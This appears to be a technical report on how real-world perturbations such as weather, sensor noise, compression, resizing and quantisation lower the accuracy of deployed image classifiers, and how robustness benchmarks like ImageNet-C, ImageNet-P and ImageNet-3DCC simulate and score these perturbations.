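# Perturbations that degrade deployed image classifiers, and how robustness tests simulate them

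## From scene to label: what can change after deployment

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as a species of bird, a kind of tissue or a type of traffic sign. Nearly all classifiers in use today are neural networks, which are long chains of multiplications and additions whose constants, called weights, come from training on labelled examples. Developers judge a network by its accuracy on test images that were not used in training. These usually come from the same source as the training images and are processed by the same software. After deployment, most of these conditions soon change. Lenses get dirty, fog comes down, or a supplier replaces a chip. A perturbation is any change to a classifier's input or stored weights that leaves the correct label the same, such as mist in front of a stop sign.

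Most experiments on perturbations use ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs in 1,000 classes, and two main designs of network. A convolutional network slides small filters over the image, building up from edges and textures to whole objects. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and computes how strongly each patch relates to every other. The two designs can have very similar accuracy on clean images. In *Traffic Sign Recognition in Autonomous Driving*, Zhao, Qi and colleagues (2026) trained both on about a million images of 454 types of sign. ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, labelled 92.6% of the test signs correctly, and a standard vision transformer labelled 92.4% correctly.

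### A traffic sign on its way to a label

In a car that reads traffic signs, for example, a camera films the road, a detector finds and cuts out regions that look like signs, and a classifier labels each cut-out.

The first changes happen before any light reaches the car. Fog lowers contrast and shortens the distance at which a camera can make out a sign. But bad weather does not always hurt the system as a whole. *Multi-Modal Traffic Sign Detection with Semantic Attributes for Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that an in-car system missed 0.52% of signs in clear weather, 0.34% in moderate rain and 0.27% in heavy snow. The proposed explanation is that people drive more slowly in rain and snow, so the camera captures more frames of each sign. That is plausible, but the figures come from different drives past different signs, so they do not show how snow affects a single image.

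The next place the image can change is the lens, where rain leaves drops. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) describes a road test in heavy rain in which a brake light reflected in such drops was detected as a sign. The classifier that runs after the detector returned "unknown", so the system did not report a false speed limit.

Behind the lens, the sensor turns light into an electrical signal. At dusk there is less light, so the camera has to compensate. It can hold the shutter open longer, which blurs a sign that the car is passing, or it can amplify the signal. Amplification may add noise, as Baek, Park and colleagues (2024) note in *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution*.

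A camera's image signal processor (ISP) turns raw sensor readings into a finished colour image by removing noise, correcting the white balance and adjusting the colours. A firmware update can retune any of these steps, after which every image differs slightly from the ones in the training set, even though the classifier has not changed. *Edge AI Deployment Beyond Models* (2026) warns engineers that the model receives the output of a sensor path and a software path, and that a correct model can fail when either one changes.

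Many systems also compress the image before sending it to the computer. If someone lowers the quality setting to save bandwidth, blocky artefacts appear around the digits on a speed-limit sign. Faults in the transfer can corrupt part of a frame.

The computer must then decode the compressed image back into pixels and resize it to the dimensions that the network expects. Decoding a JPEG file involves a mathematical transform that some software libraries replace with a faster approximation, so two decoders can produce slightly different pixels from the same file. *Characterizing and Taming Model Instability Across Edge Devices* (2020) reports a test in which an app ran on five phones with a fixed set of photographs. Only two of the phones gave predictions or confidences that differed from the rest, and those two had also decoded the JPEG files differently. The differences disappeared with PNG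 files, which lose no information.

Resizing can vary even more, because software can use many different formulas to estimate pixel values at positions where none existed. *SysNoise* (2023), a benchmark of mismatches between training and deployment software, covers four decoders and eleven resizing methods. For a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, switching the decoder lowered accuracy by about 1 percentage point, and the worst change of resizing method lowered it by 1.7 points.

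The changes described so far alter the image, but the classifier's weights can also change. An engineer may round them to fewer bits so they fit on a cheaper chip (quantisation), and a memory chip running at low voltage may return some bits incorrectly.

The arithmetic can differ even when the image and the weights stay the same. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the result. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 gives 0, because the 1 is lost in rounding, while 100,000,000 − 100,000,000 + 1 gives 1. A new processor or software library may add the same numbers in a different order. In *INT8 Quantization Makes ARM Edge Inference Dispatch-Invariant*, Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra (2026) kept the processor, weights and images fixed and swapped only the software component that carries out the calculations. The numerical output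 of a small convolutional network changed on all 1,000 test images, but the label stayed the same on every one.

Coarser arithmetic can do more damage. *What Input Resolution Is Required for Bird Species Identification* (Nishikawa, 2026) tested six networks on a small onboard computer for a bird-identification system at wind farms. Three convolutional networks lost almost nothing in half precision, which uses 16 bits per number. A small vision transformer lost 4 to 7 points at the higher image resolutions. A much larger transformer, built entirely in half precision, gave identical output for 1,881 of 1,882 test images because some of its intermediate values exceeded 65,504, the largest number the format can hold. This faulty build ran about twice as fast as the correct one, so it would have done better in a speed test.

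The last thing that can change is the set of correct labels. A classifier's list of possible labels is fixed at training, but new categories can appear later. For example, Germany introduced new traffic signs in 2020, and a classifier with an older list cannot label them correctly. This report does not count this as a perturbation, because the correct label itself is new. It belongs to the wider category of distribution shift, which covers any difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use.

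### Input, parameters and the accuracy drop

The classifier can be written as f(x; w), where x is the input image, w is the stored weights and f is the calculation that turns them into a label. For a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels, x is a list of 150,528 numbers. For ResNet-50, w is a list of about 25.6 million. An input perturbation replaces x with x′, so the classifier computes f(x′; w). Weather, lens, sensor, ISP, compression, decoding and resizing all act in this way. A parameter perturbation replaces w with w′, which gives f(x; w′).

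Changes in the arithmetic are hard to classify as perturbations of either the input x or the weights w. Adding numbers in a different order leaves both unchanged and affects only the execution of the classifier f. With half precision, the weights and the intermediate results both lose digits. In practice such changes resemble parameter perturbations, because they come with the device and affect every image it processes.

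A drop of water may spoil twenty frames and then run off the lens, and a system that combines several frames of the same sign can outvote the bad ones. A damaged weight affects every frame until someone reloads the file. But the correct weights are known, so a program can check w′ against a stored copy or a checksum at any time. It can't do the same for x′, because on the road there is no clean x to compare it with.

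The usual measure of harm is the accuracy drop:

accuracy drop = clean accuracy − accuracy under the perturbation

Clean accuracy is the share of unperturbed test images that the classifier labels correctly. The accuracy drop is clean accuracy minus accuracy on the perturbed images, in percentage points. Suppose a sign classifier labels 950 of 1,000 clean images correctly, and 890 of the same 1,000 after a tester adds fog. The accuracy drop is 95.0 − 89.0 = 6.0 points, but the number of errors more than doubles, from 50 to 110.

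The drop in accuracy is also a net figure. If the fog made 70 correct labels wrong and 10 wrong labels correct, 80 labels changed but the number of correct labels fell by only 60. Some tests therefore also count how often the label changes, whether or not the original label was correct.

A proper measure of accuracy drop compares accuracy on the same images with and without the perturbation. Zhao and colleagues measured 87.7% for ResNet-50 on sign images smaller than 30 × 30 pixels, against 92.6% on the whole test set. Distance may not explain all of this 4.9-point gap, because the small images are a separate selection and may contain a different mix of signs.

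The accuracy drops from individual software mismatches do not simply add up when the mismatches are combined. In *SysNoise*, the worst combination lowered a ResNet-50's accuracy by 3.95 points, from 76.39% to 72.44%. This is below the clean accuracy of the smaller ResNet-34, so the mismatches cancelled the benefit of using the larger network. Rounding the weights to 8 bits lowered accuracy by 0.06 points when it was the only change, but by 1.09 points when added to the other mismatches.

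### General and application-specific perturbations

General perturbations can affect almost any image classifier, because every camera has a noisy sensor, nearly every system resizes its images, and every network keeps its weights in memory. Others are specific to one use, such as a change of stain in pathology or raindrops on a windscreen. Air turbulence is negligible for a car reading a sign at 50 metres, but it matters for Nishikawa's wind-farm cameras, which have to identify birds a kilometre away. Nishikawa calculates that ordinary turbulence over that distance leaves only about 62 distinguishable points across a 1.5-metre wingspan, and strong turbulence about 15.

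The two groups overlap. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, the standard test of general robustness. ImageNet-C includes fog, frost and snow, although fog matters a great deal for images taken from a car and not at all for images taken through a microscope. Tests for one application also include general perturbations. The twelve conditions in the traffic-sign collection used in *From Snow to Rain* (2026) include blur and noise as well as weather.

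*A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (Becker, Weiss and colleagues, 2026) sorts image faults by their source as well as their appearance. This is more useful than sorting by appearance alone, because blur from different sources affects an image differently. A badly focused lens blurs objects according to their distance, a moving car blurs along its direction of travel, and an overly strong noise filter tends to smooth the whole picture evenly. A classifier that copes with one kind of blur may still fail on another.

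### Accidents and attacks

All the perturbations so far arise on their own, but an opponent chooses an adversarial perturbation to cause an error. The opponent often uses knowledge of f and w to find the few pixel changes that do the most damage.

Hendrycks and Dietterich define corruption robustness as an average and adversarial robustness as a worst case. Let y be the correct label and c a corruption, meaning a digital operation that imitates a perturbation. Corruption robustness is the average probability that f(c(x); w) = y over the corruptions c that one expects to meet. Adversarial robustness is the minimum probability that f(x + δ; w) = y over all changes δ whose size is below some small limit b. The minimum is used for attacks because an attacker searches for the worst δ, whereas perturbations such as weather are not chosen to make the classifier fail.

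A classifier's average accuracy in bad conditions depends heavily on how often each condition occurs. Suppose it scores 93% in light rain, 91% in low sun and 70% in dense fog. If all three count equally, the average is 84.7%. If they make up 80%, 18% and 2% of the bad conditions on a particular route, the average is 92.2%. A safety engineer may care more about the worst score, which is 70% in both cases. A deliberate attack could push accuracy much lower than any of these natural conditions does.

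A physical change that is harmless on average can be dangerous when an opponent exploits it. In Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra's experiment, differences in the order of addition changed no labels. But they also cite earlier work in which researchers crafted images right at the boundary between two labels, and switching processors was enough to change the label.

Defences do not transfer reliably between adversarial attacks and software mismatches. Adversarial training (training on images that an attack has altered) made networks more sensitive to most of the mismatches in *SysNoise*. A good score against attacks is therefore a poor predictor of how well a network will handle a new JPEG decoder.

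### How testers imitate a perturbation

The easiest way to simulate a perturbation is to use a program to add noise, blur or fog to clean test photographs. The tester can control the strength exactly and measure the drop in accuracy by comparing results on the edited and original photographs. But the originals have already passed through a lens, a sensor and an image signal processor (ISP), so the added noise doesn't go through the camera's noise filter as real sensor noise does. Real fog also thickens with distance, which a flat photograph doesn't record.

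Rendering can simulate the scene as well as the camera. For *Synset Signset Germany*, Sielemann, Loercher and colleagues (2025) built traffic signs as three-dimensional objects, lit them, and computed what a camera would record, including the spread of light in a particular 35 mm lens, exposure errors and noise. Every setting is known for every image, and rare signs are as easy to produce as common ones. However, the test covers only what is modelled, and this model leaves out the reflective coating that makes real signs shine in headlights. A network that scored 99.9% on real photographs got 89.4% of the rendered signs right, and 87.4% when a faster renderer drew the same scenes. Some of the drop from real photographs may be due to harder conditions and some to the artificial look of the images, but these figures alone are not enough to tell how much each contributes. The two-point gap between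 renderers comes from the rendering itself, since the scenes were the same.

In recapture, a real camera photographs existing images again. Baek and colleagues displayed test photographs on a large screen in a dark room and photographed them under different lighting and camera settings. The images therefore pass through a real lens, sensor and ISP, and the tester still knows the correct label. But the camera is photographing a flat screen instead of a real scene, so everything is at one distance, and the displayed photographs still carry the noise and processing of the camera that first took them. The setup also leaves out physical weather such as rain.

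To simulate perturbations of w, the tester rounds the stored weights or flips chosen bits in them, then runs clean images through the altered network. The tester controls exactly how many bits change and where, but someone has to measure the hardware to learn how often a real memory chip fails or whether its faults cluster in one place.

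## Standard corruption tests and how they are scored

Hendrycks and Dietterich built ImageNet-C by applying 15 corruptions, each at five severities, to the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, which developers keep apart from the training images. This gives 75 altered copies of each image, or 3.75 million test images. Each copy keeps the label of its original.

The corruptions form four groups: noise, blur, weather and digital. Many are partly random, so each image gets its own fog pattern, for example. The table below shows the main setting for each corruption and its values at the lowest and highest severity. The values come from yamle, a Python library that contains an adapted copy of the original code. Its version of motion blur works slightly differently from the original.

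| Group | Corruption | What the setting controls | Level 1 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian noise | Standard deviation of the added random values (black = 0, white = 1) | 0.08 | 0.38 |
| Noise | Shot noise | Average light particles counted at a white pixel; fewer means more noise | 60 | 3 |
| Noise | Impulse noise | Share of colour values set to the minimum or maximum | 3% | 27% |
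| Blur | Defocus blur | Radius of the disc into which each point spreads | 3 pixels | 10 pixels |
| Blur | Glass blur | Largest distance over which neighbouring pixels swap places | 1 pixel | 4 pixels |
| Blur | Motion blur | Spread of the smear along one direction | 3 pixels | 15 pixels |
| Blur | Zoom blur | Largest enlargement among the zoomed copies in the average | 1.1× | 1.3× |
| Weather | Snow | Density of the snow layer (flake size and streaks also change) | 0.10 | 0.55 |
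| Weather | Frost | Weight of a picture of frost blended into the image | 0.40 | 0.75 |
| Weather | Fog | Thickness of a random cloud pattern | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| Weather | Brightness | Amount added to the brightness of every pixel | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Digital | Contrast | Share of each pixel's difference from the average that remains | 40% | 5% |
| Digital | Elastic transform | Largest skew of the whole image, as a share of its width (local stretching also changes) | 10% | 2% |
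| Digital | Pixelate | Size to which the program shrinks the image before enlarging it again | 60% | 25% |
| Digital | JPEG compression | Quality setting | 25 | 7 |

Hendrycks and Dietterich intend ImageNet-C only for testing and ask researchers not to train on its corruptions, because the score should measure how well a network classifies images with corruptions that were absent from its training. They cite earlier work in which networks trained on one type of blur did not generalise to other types. They supply four extra corruptions for tuning models during development: speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter (rain or mud on the lens) and changes in colour saturation.

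The released images are JPEG files, so an image with added noise has also been lightly compressed. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) reports that the released files are significantly harder to classify than images corrupted in memory by the same code. Scores from the two versions are therefore not comparable.

### Corruption error and mCE

For each corruption c and severity s, the tester measures the error rate E(s, c), which is the share of images that the model labels incorrectly. A plain average of these rates would mix easy and hard corruptions. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore divide by the errors of a reference model, AlexNet, a convolutional network from 2012. Its average error was 92.3% under impulse noise but only 56.5% under changed brightness. The corruption error (CE) for one corruption is:

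CE(c) = [E(1, c) + … + E(5, c)] of the model ÷ [E(1, c) + … + E(5, c)] of AlexNet

The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average of the 15 values of CE. AlexNet itself scores 100% by definition, and lower is better.

Suppose a model mislabels 30, 40, 50, 65 and 80% of the images at the five severities of fog, and the reference model mislabels 60, 70, 80, 90 and 95%. The sums are 265 and 395, so the CE is 265/395, or about 67%. This means the model makes about two-thirds as many errors as the reference. The CE is different from the model's average error rate in fog, which is 265/5 = 53%.

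A model can get a low mCE just by being more accurate on clean images. To separate the two effects, the relative corruption error subtracts each model's clean error at every severity:

relative CE(c) = sum over s of [E(s, c) − clean error] of the model ÷ the same sum for AlexNet

The relative mCE is again the average over the 15 corruptions. If the model in the example has a clean error of 20% and the reference has one of 45%, the sums become 265 − 100 = 165 and 395 − 225 = 170, so the relative CE is 97%. Fog raises the model's error by almost as many percentage points as it raises the reference's, and most of the model's advantage in the ordinary CE comes from its lower clean error.

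Dividing by AlexNet's errors also gives more weight to improvements on the corruptions that AlexNet handled better. Reducing a model's average error on a corruption by one percentage point lowers its CE by 1.8 points for brightness (1/0.565) but by only 1.1 points for impulse noise (1/0.923).

### ImageNet-P and the flip rate

Hendrycks and Dietterich released a second test, ImageNet-P, to measure how stable a classifier's labels are under very small changes. It turns each validation image into short sequences of more than 30 frames, using ten kinds of change: Gaussian noise, shot noise, motion blur, zoom blur, snow, brightness, sideways movement, rotation, tilt and scale. In most sequences, each frame differs slightly from the one before. For example, the picture may slide sideways by one pixel per frame.

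The flip probability is the share of neighbouring frames that receive different labels. For m sequences of n frames each:

flip probability = number of label changes ÷ [m × (n − 1)]

For noise sequences, the tester instead compares every frame with the clean image, because each frame is that image with fresh noise. The flip rate is the model's flip probability divided by AlexNet's. For example, a sequence of 31 frames allows 30 comparisons. If the label differs in three of them, the flip probability is 10%, and if AlexNet's is 20%, the flip rate is 50%. The mean flip rate is the average over the ten kinds of change.

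In the 2019 experiments, ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, changed its label in 15.6% of pairs of neighbouring frames when the picture was gradually rescaled. Some networks ranked differently on the two tests. VGG-19, an older convolutional network, had a worse mCE than ResNet-18 (88.9% against 84.7%) but a better mean flip rate (66.9% against 72.8%).

The flip rate does not depend on the correct label. A classifier that assigned every image the same label would have a perfect flip rate of zero, so the flip rate is only useful alongside a measure of accuracy.

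### Scores in 2019 and since

In the best-known result from their 2019 paper, Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that robustness in itself had barely changed between AlexNet and ResNet-50. The mCE fell from 100% to 76.7%, but the relative mCE rose slightly, to 105.0%. In the published error rates, AlexNet's error rose from 43.5% on clean images to an average of 78.9% on corrupted ones, an increase of about 35 percentage points. ResNet-50's rose from 23.9% to about 61%, an increase of about 37 points.

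ResNet-50's relative CE varied widely around that average. It was 62% for brightness and 79% for fog, but 146% for elastic transform. The conclusion also did not hold for every network of the time. ResNeXt-101, a larger design derived from ResNet, had a relative mCE of 80.1%, so it lost clearly fewer accuracy points than AlexNet.

The same paper shows why a test needs many corruptions. When Hendrycks and Dietterich added a noise-removal step in front of ResNet-50, the mCE worsened from 76.7% to 82.1%. They suggest that the step removed fine detail from images that had no noise, a problem that a test with noise alone could have missed.

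Newer networks do much better. *Suppress and Diversify* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) lists an mCE of 76.7% for the original ResNet-50 and 66.5% for the same design trained with a modern recipe, including stronger data augmentation (training on altered copies of the images). ConvNeXt-base, a convolutional network from 2022, scores 53.6%. The paper's own training method, which favours internal features that change little when the image is corrupted, lowers ConvNeXt-base's mCE to 50.7% but also reduces its accuracy on clean images from 84.0% to 82.9%.

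These figures show the direction of progress, but they are not the best results reported. *DINOv3* (2025) describes a general-purpose vision model that learned from unlabeled images. With a simple classifier trained on top, the model had the best ImageNet-C result in a comparison with other large vision models.

It is hard to name one best score because papers use the same images in different ways:

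- Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness Emerges Early in Training Dynamics, but Is Not Preserved*, report accuracy instead of mCE. Their ResNet-50 rises from 39.2% to 46.5% with a new training method and an improved recipe. The starting value fits the 2019 result, since an average error of about 61% means an accuracy of about 39%.
- *Position Aware Layer Queries for Test Time Training in Vision Language Models* (2026) gives an accuracy of 53.0% at severity 5 only, the highest in its comparison. That method keeps adjusting the model on the corrupted test images, without their labels, so it should not be ranked against a model that stays fixed.
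- *VLM-RobustBench* (2026) applies the mCE formula to models that answer questions about images. It has 49 corruption types, most of them at three severities, and its own reference model. The best score on one of its question sets is 62.9%, which has nothing to do with a 62.9% on ImageNet-C.

### CLIP and DINOv2 under nine perturbations

Many recent classifiers are built on a foundation model, a large network that turns an image into an embedding, a list of numbers that other programs can use. In *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested six foundation models: four versions of OpenAI's CLIP, trained on 400 million image-text pairs, and two of Meta's DINOv2, trained on 142 million unlabeled images. They applied nine perturbations: JPEG compression, brightness, contrast, defocus blur, elastic distortion, fog, frost, Gaussian noise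 and glass blur.

The study measures how far the embeddings of one image spread out as the strength of a perturbation varies. Each embedding has length 1, so all of them lie on the surface of a sphere with radius 1. Liu and colleagues took five evenly spaced strengths of each perturbation and calculated three measures, where 0 means no change:

- The cosine measure is (1 − the smallest cosine between any two embeddings) ÷ 2. It reaches 1 when two embeddings point in opposite directions.
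- The Euclidean measure is half the largest distance between any two embeddings. It always equals the square root of the cosine measure, so it adds no information.
- DivergenceRadius is the radius of the smallest ball that contains all the embeddings.

The cosine measure depends only on the two most distant embeddings, while DivergenceRadius depends on how all of them are spread. For three embeddings spaced evenly around a circle, 120 degrees apart, the cosine measure is 0.75, but DivergenceRadius is 1, its maximum.

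To see the effect on labels, Liu and colleagues used one of the CLIP models as a zero-shot classifier, which needs no labelled training images. It compares the image's embedding with the embeddings of the class names and picks the closest. For DINOv2, they trained a single layer on labelled ImageNet images and left the rest of the model unchanged.

| Perturbation | CLIP, zero-shot: accuracy | Accuracy drop | DINOv2, trained layer: accuracy | Accuracy drop |
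|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.4% | – | 86.6% | – |
| Glass blur | 59.0% | 9.4 points | 82.9% | 3.7 points |
| Defocus blur | 60.1% | 8.3 points | 82.2% | 4.4 points |
| Frost | 61.4% | 7.0 points | 83.6% | 3.0 points |
| JPEG compression | 65.1% | 3.3 points | 84.6% | 2.0 points |
| Gaussian noise | 66.0% | 2.4 points | 85.7% | 0.9 points |
| Contrast | 67.3% | 1.1 points | 86.4% | 0.2 points |

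DINOv2 lost less in every row, but the two classifiers also differ in size and in how they choose a label, so the table does not show that DINOv2's training makes a model more robust. In a fairer comparison, between CLIP and DINOv2 models of the same design and size, DINOv2's embeddings were more stable under JPEG compression (a DivergenceRadius of 0.038, against 0.084 for CLIP) but less stable under defocus blur (0.146 against 0.108).

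These drops are small partly because the perturbations were mostly milder than in ImageNet-C. JPEG quality ranged from 30 to 70, while in ImageNet-C it ranges from 25 down to 7. The strongest Gaussian noise had a standard deviation of 0.10, between levels 1 and 2 of ImageNet-C. The table therefore doesn't show that noise hardly matters.

Across the nine perturbations, the embedding measures correlated strongly with the accuracy drop (0.89 to 0.94). Because the measures need no labels, a team could apply the perturbations to pictures from its own cameras and estimate roughly which perturbations will reduce accuracy most.

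But embeddings can be stable and still lack the information needed to classify images. When Liu and colleagues trained CLIP only to keep its embeddings stable under JPEG compression, DivergenceRadius fell to 0.01 and zero-shot accuracy fell to 0.16%. When they also trained it to stay close to the original model's embeddings of clean images, accuracy was 67.99%, almost as high as the original model's.

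### 3D Common Corruptions

The fog and defocus blur in ImageNet-C do not vary with an object's distance from the camera. Kar and colleagues proposed 3D Common Corruptions in 2022 to make such effects depend on the scene.

The method uses a depth map, which gives the distance from the camera to whatever is visible at each pixel. A program can then add more fog to distant pixels, or keep one distance sharp and blur everything nearer or farther away. It can also calculate how much each object would smear if the camera moved, since near objects shift more than distant ones. ImageNet photographs come without depth measurements, so another network must estimate depth from the picture, and errors in that estimate cause errors in the fog or blur.

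The ImageNet version, ImageNet-3DCC, has 12 corruptions. Some have little to do with depth, such as bit errors, which imitate damage to compressed data during transmission. Bit errors can greatly reduce accuracy. *Later Is Better*, a 2026 paper on speeding up vision transformers by processing fewer image patches, reports that the small transformer DeiT-S averaged about 42% accuracy at severity 5, but only about 16% under bit errors.

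The more realistic geometry of ImageNet-3DCC seems to make little difference to how networks rank. In *Suppress and Diversify*, by Yang and colleagues, eleven baseline networks rank in the same order on ImageNet-C and ImageNet-3DCC, apart from one tie. ResNet-50 has an mCE of 76.7% on ImageNet-C and 73.2% on ImageNet-3DCC, and ConvNeXt-base has 53.6% and 53.1%. A team that only wants to choose between networks may therefore learn little from running both tests, but it has more reason to use the depth-based one if it wants to know how a particular network behaves in fog.

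### What a severity level means

Designers chose the settings for each severity level separately for each corruption, so the levels are not a common scale across corruptions. Becker and colleagues examined how strong the levels are as part of their work on sorting image faults.

Their taxonomy classifies each fault by cause and effect. It divides causes into four stages: the environment, the sensor and optics, the image processing and compression, and the transfer of data through the system. It divides effects, meaning what the fault looks like, into eleven categories, such as noise, blur, colour, exposure and obstruction. ImageNet-C mixes causes and effects, since "noise" and "blur" are appearances while "weather" is a cause.

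To measure strength, Becker and colleagues compared each corrupted image with its clean original in three ways:

- PSNR (peak signal-to-noise ratio) is based on the average squared difference between pixel values. With values from 0 to 255, it equals 10 × log₁₀(255² ÷ mean squared difference), in decibels (dB). Lower values mean a stronger corruption. At 20 dB, the typical pixel is wrong by 10% of the full range.
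- SSIM (structural similarity) compares brightness, contrast and pattern in small regions of the two images. Identical images score 1, so Becker and colleagues report 1 − SSIM, which rises with the strength of the corruption.
- LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity) passes both images through a trained neural network and measures how far its internal features differ. Higher values mean a greater difference.

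The same severity level can change an image by very different amounts, depending on the corruption. At level 5, Gaussian noise has a PSNR of 10.6 dB, so the typical pixel is wrong by about 30% of the range. JPEG compression at level 5 has a PSNR of 24.4 dB, an error of about 6%, which is close to defocus blur at level 1 (24.6 dB).

Some corruptions do not even get steadily stronger:

| Corruption | Measure | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
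|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elastic transform | PSNR (dB) | 14.4 | 12.8 | 18.7 | 18.6 | 18.2 |
| Elastic transform | LPIPS | 0.424 | 0.511 | 0.207 | 0.332 | 0.404 |
| Saturation | PSNR (dB) | 22.9 | 20.8 | 22.9 | 15.5 | 12.7 |
| Saturation | LPIPS | 0.112 | 0.187 | 0.083 | 0.256 | 0.337 |
| Frost | PSNR (dB) | 12.4 | 10.6 | 9.7 | 10.3 | 9.8 |
| Frost | LPIPS | 0.248 | 0.342 | 0.394 | 0.403 | 0.434 |

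Elastic transform is weaker at level 3 than at level 2 on both measures, and even level 5 is weaker than level 1. This is because, in yamle's code, levels 1 and 2 skew the whole image by up to 10% and 20% of its width, while levels 3 to 5 skew it by at most 2% and add fine ripples. Saturation also changes after level 2, from reducing the colour to exaggerating it.

For frost, the measures disagree. PSNR suggests that level 4 is slightly weaker than level 3, and LPIPS that it is slightly stronger.

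None of the three measures shows how hard an image is to classify. A skewed photograph of a dog differs from the original at almost every pixel but may still be easy to recognise. Becker and colleagues also tested object detectors, which have to locate objects as well as name them, so their performance results do not carry over directly to classifiers. The elastic transform results have a further problem, because the program distorts the image without updating the labelled object positions to match. The image measurements do not depend on the type of model, but they were made on photographs from COCO and could differ somewhat on ImageNet.

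Severity 5, the highest level, may corrupt some images too much for a fair test. Hendrycks and Dietterich write that the corruptions can range "from negligible to pulverizing". If even a careful person could not tell what a picture shows, a wrong label is not much of a fault, and a correct one may come from a lucky guess or from the background. Yet some papers report only severity 5, and it usually contributes more errors to the mCE than any other level. Publishing the accuracy at each severity would let readers judge which levels are usable.

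## Sensor noise, exposure and camera settings

Two photographs of a still scene, taken a moment apart with the same camera, never match exactly. Light arrives as separate particles called photons, and the number that lands on each pixel varies at random. The camera's electronics also add small errors. How much these errors matter depends mainly on how much light the camera collects.

### From photons to pixel values

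The European Machine Vision Association maintains an industry standard for measuring camera sensors. The sensor model in EMVA (2021) follows one pixel through one exposure:

1. Photons hit the pixel during the exposure.
2. The pixel turns a fraction of them into electrons. This fraction is the quantum efficiency.
3. The electronics convert the collected charge into a voltage and amplify it.
4. A converter rounds the result to a whole number, which is the pixel value.

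Shot noise comes from the light itself. If a pixel collects N electrons on average, the count varies between exposures with a standard deviation of √N. Read noise comes from the circuits that read out and amplify the charge, and it does not depend on brightness. Rounding the signal to a digital value adds a little more noise, as does heat, which frees extra electrons during long exposures.

The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) is the signal divided by the standard deviation of the noise. With a read noise of r electrons, and leaving out the rounding, it is:

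SNR = N ÷ √(N + r²)

Suppose for simplicity that every photon frees one electron. With 10,000 photons and no read noise, the SNR is 10,000 ÷ 100 = 100. With 100 photons and a read noise of 5 electrons, it is 100 ÷ √125, or about 9. The table below uses a read noise of 5 electrons.

| Photons | Shot noise | Total noise | SNR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | 100.1 | 99.9 |
| 1,000 | 31.6 | 32.0 | 31.2 |
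| 100 | 10.0 | 11.2 | 8.9 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 5.9 | 1.7 |

In good light, read noise hardly matters, and quadrupling the light doubles the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR). In very dim light, read noise dominates, and the SNR falls almost in proportion to the light.

A pixel also saturates, meaning that beyond some level, more light no longer raises its value. A white sign in full sun may therefore turn into a blank patch, and later processing cannot recover the lost detail. If the pixel in the example saturates at 10,000 electrons, the strongest signal it can record is about 1,800 times the level at which signal and noise are equal.

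### Fixed patterns and dead pixels

Some errors stay the same from one image to the next. Pixels differ slightly in their sensitivity and in the value they record in the dark, and whole rows or columns can differ from their neighbours. Averaging several frames reduces shot noise and read noise, but not this fixed pattern.

It is unclear how much fixed noise patterns matter in current cameras. EMVA warns that modern sensors may show row and column differences. In *Closing the Real-to-Synthetic Gap with SNIC*, Bhatt and Kaiser (2025) calibrated two phone cameras and two Sony cameras and found that fixed patterns were not a relevant part of the noise. Industrial or ageing sensors may behave differently.

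A dead pixel hardly responds to light. EMVA sets no general threshold for a defective pixel, because applications differ in whether they tolerate a few outliers. The closest common test is impulse (salt-and-pepper) noise, which turns random pixels black or white. *HOLE* (2025) applied this noise to 10% of the pixels in CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny images in ten classes. A ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 89.5% to 10.0%, which is no better than guessing, while a vision transformer still scored 62.0%.

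Salt-and-pepper noise that changes about 100 of the 1,024 pixels in a CIFAR-10 image is far harsher than a few dead pixels in a photograph. When software shrinks a photograph from 4,000 pixels across to 224 and averages properly, each new pixel combines about 320 old ones, so a single dead pixel nearly disappears. Dead pixels also stay in the same place from image to image, while salt-and-pepper noise usually moves.

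### The Poisson-Gaussian model

Shot noise follows a Poisson distribution, which describes counts of independent random events. Read noise roughly follows a Gaussian distribution, the familiar bell curve. The Poisson-Gaussian model adds the two together:

noise variance = a × brightness + b

Here a sets the shot noise and b the read noise. Suppose white corresponds to 10,000 electrons and read noise is again 5 electrons. At white, the noise is 100 electrons, or 1% of the full brightness range. A dark pixel with 100 electrons has noise of 11.2 electrons, which is 0.11% of the full range but 11% of the pixel's signal.

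To simulate sensor noise on a clean image, a program converts each pixel's brightness into an expected number of electrons, draws a random count from a Poisson distribution with that mean, adds Gaussian read noise and converts the result back to brightness. It then clips values below black or above white. *Dirty Pixels* (2017), an early paper on classifying noisy images, used this model, including the clipping.

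Both a and b must be measured. Bhatt and Kaiser photographed a plain white surface in pairs at many exposure times and ISO settings. Subtracting one photograph in a pair from the other removes everything that stays the same and leaves only the random noise. Plotting the noise variance against brightness gives a straight line with slope a and intercept b.

For the iPhone 11 Pro, this procedure underestimated the noise at high ISO. The phone smoothed plain areas even in its raw files, so the white surface looked less noisy than a textured scene shot with the same settings. Bhatt and Kaiser corrected the model with photographs of textured scenes. Anyone who relies on the noise values a phone stores in its files may therefore simulate too little noise.

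*A Physics-based Noise Formation Model for Extreme Low-light Raw Denoising* (2020) finds that this model fits noise well in daylight and moderately low light, but not in extreme darkness. For those conditions, *Dancing under the stars* (2022) adds rounding noise and row noise, in which all the pixels in a row share an error.

### Gaussian noise on a finished image

Most robustness tests simulate noise more simply, by adding an independent Gaussian random number to every pixel of a finished photograph, with the same standard deviation everywhere. *Unlocking Noise-Resistant Vision* (2025) defends this choice by arguing that the sum of many small errors tends towards a Gaussian distribution, and that readout and heat produce such noise in real sensors. Both points are reasonable for read noise in raw data, but they don't account for how the camera then processes that data.

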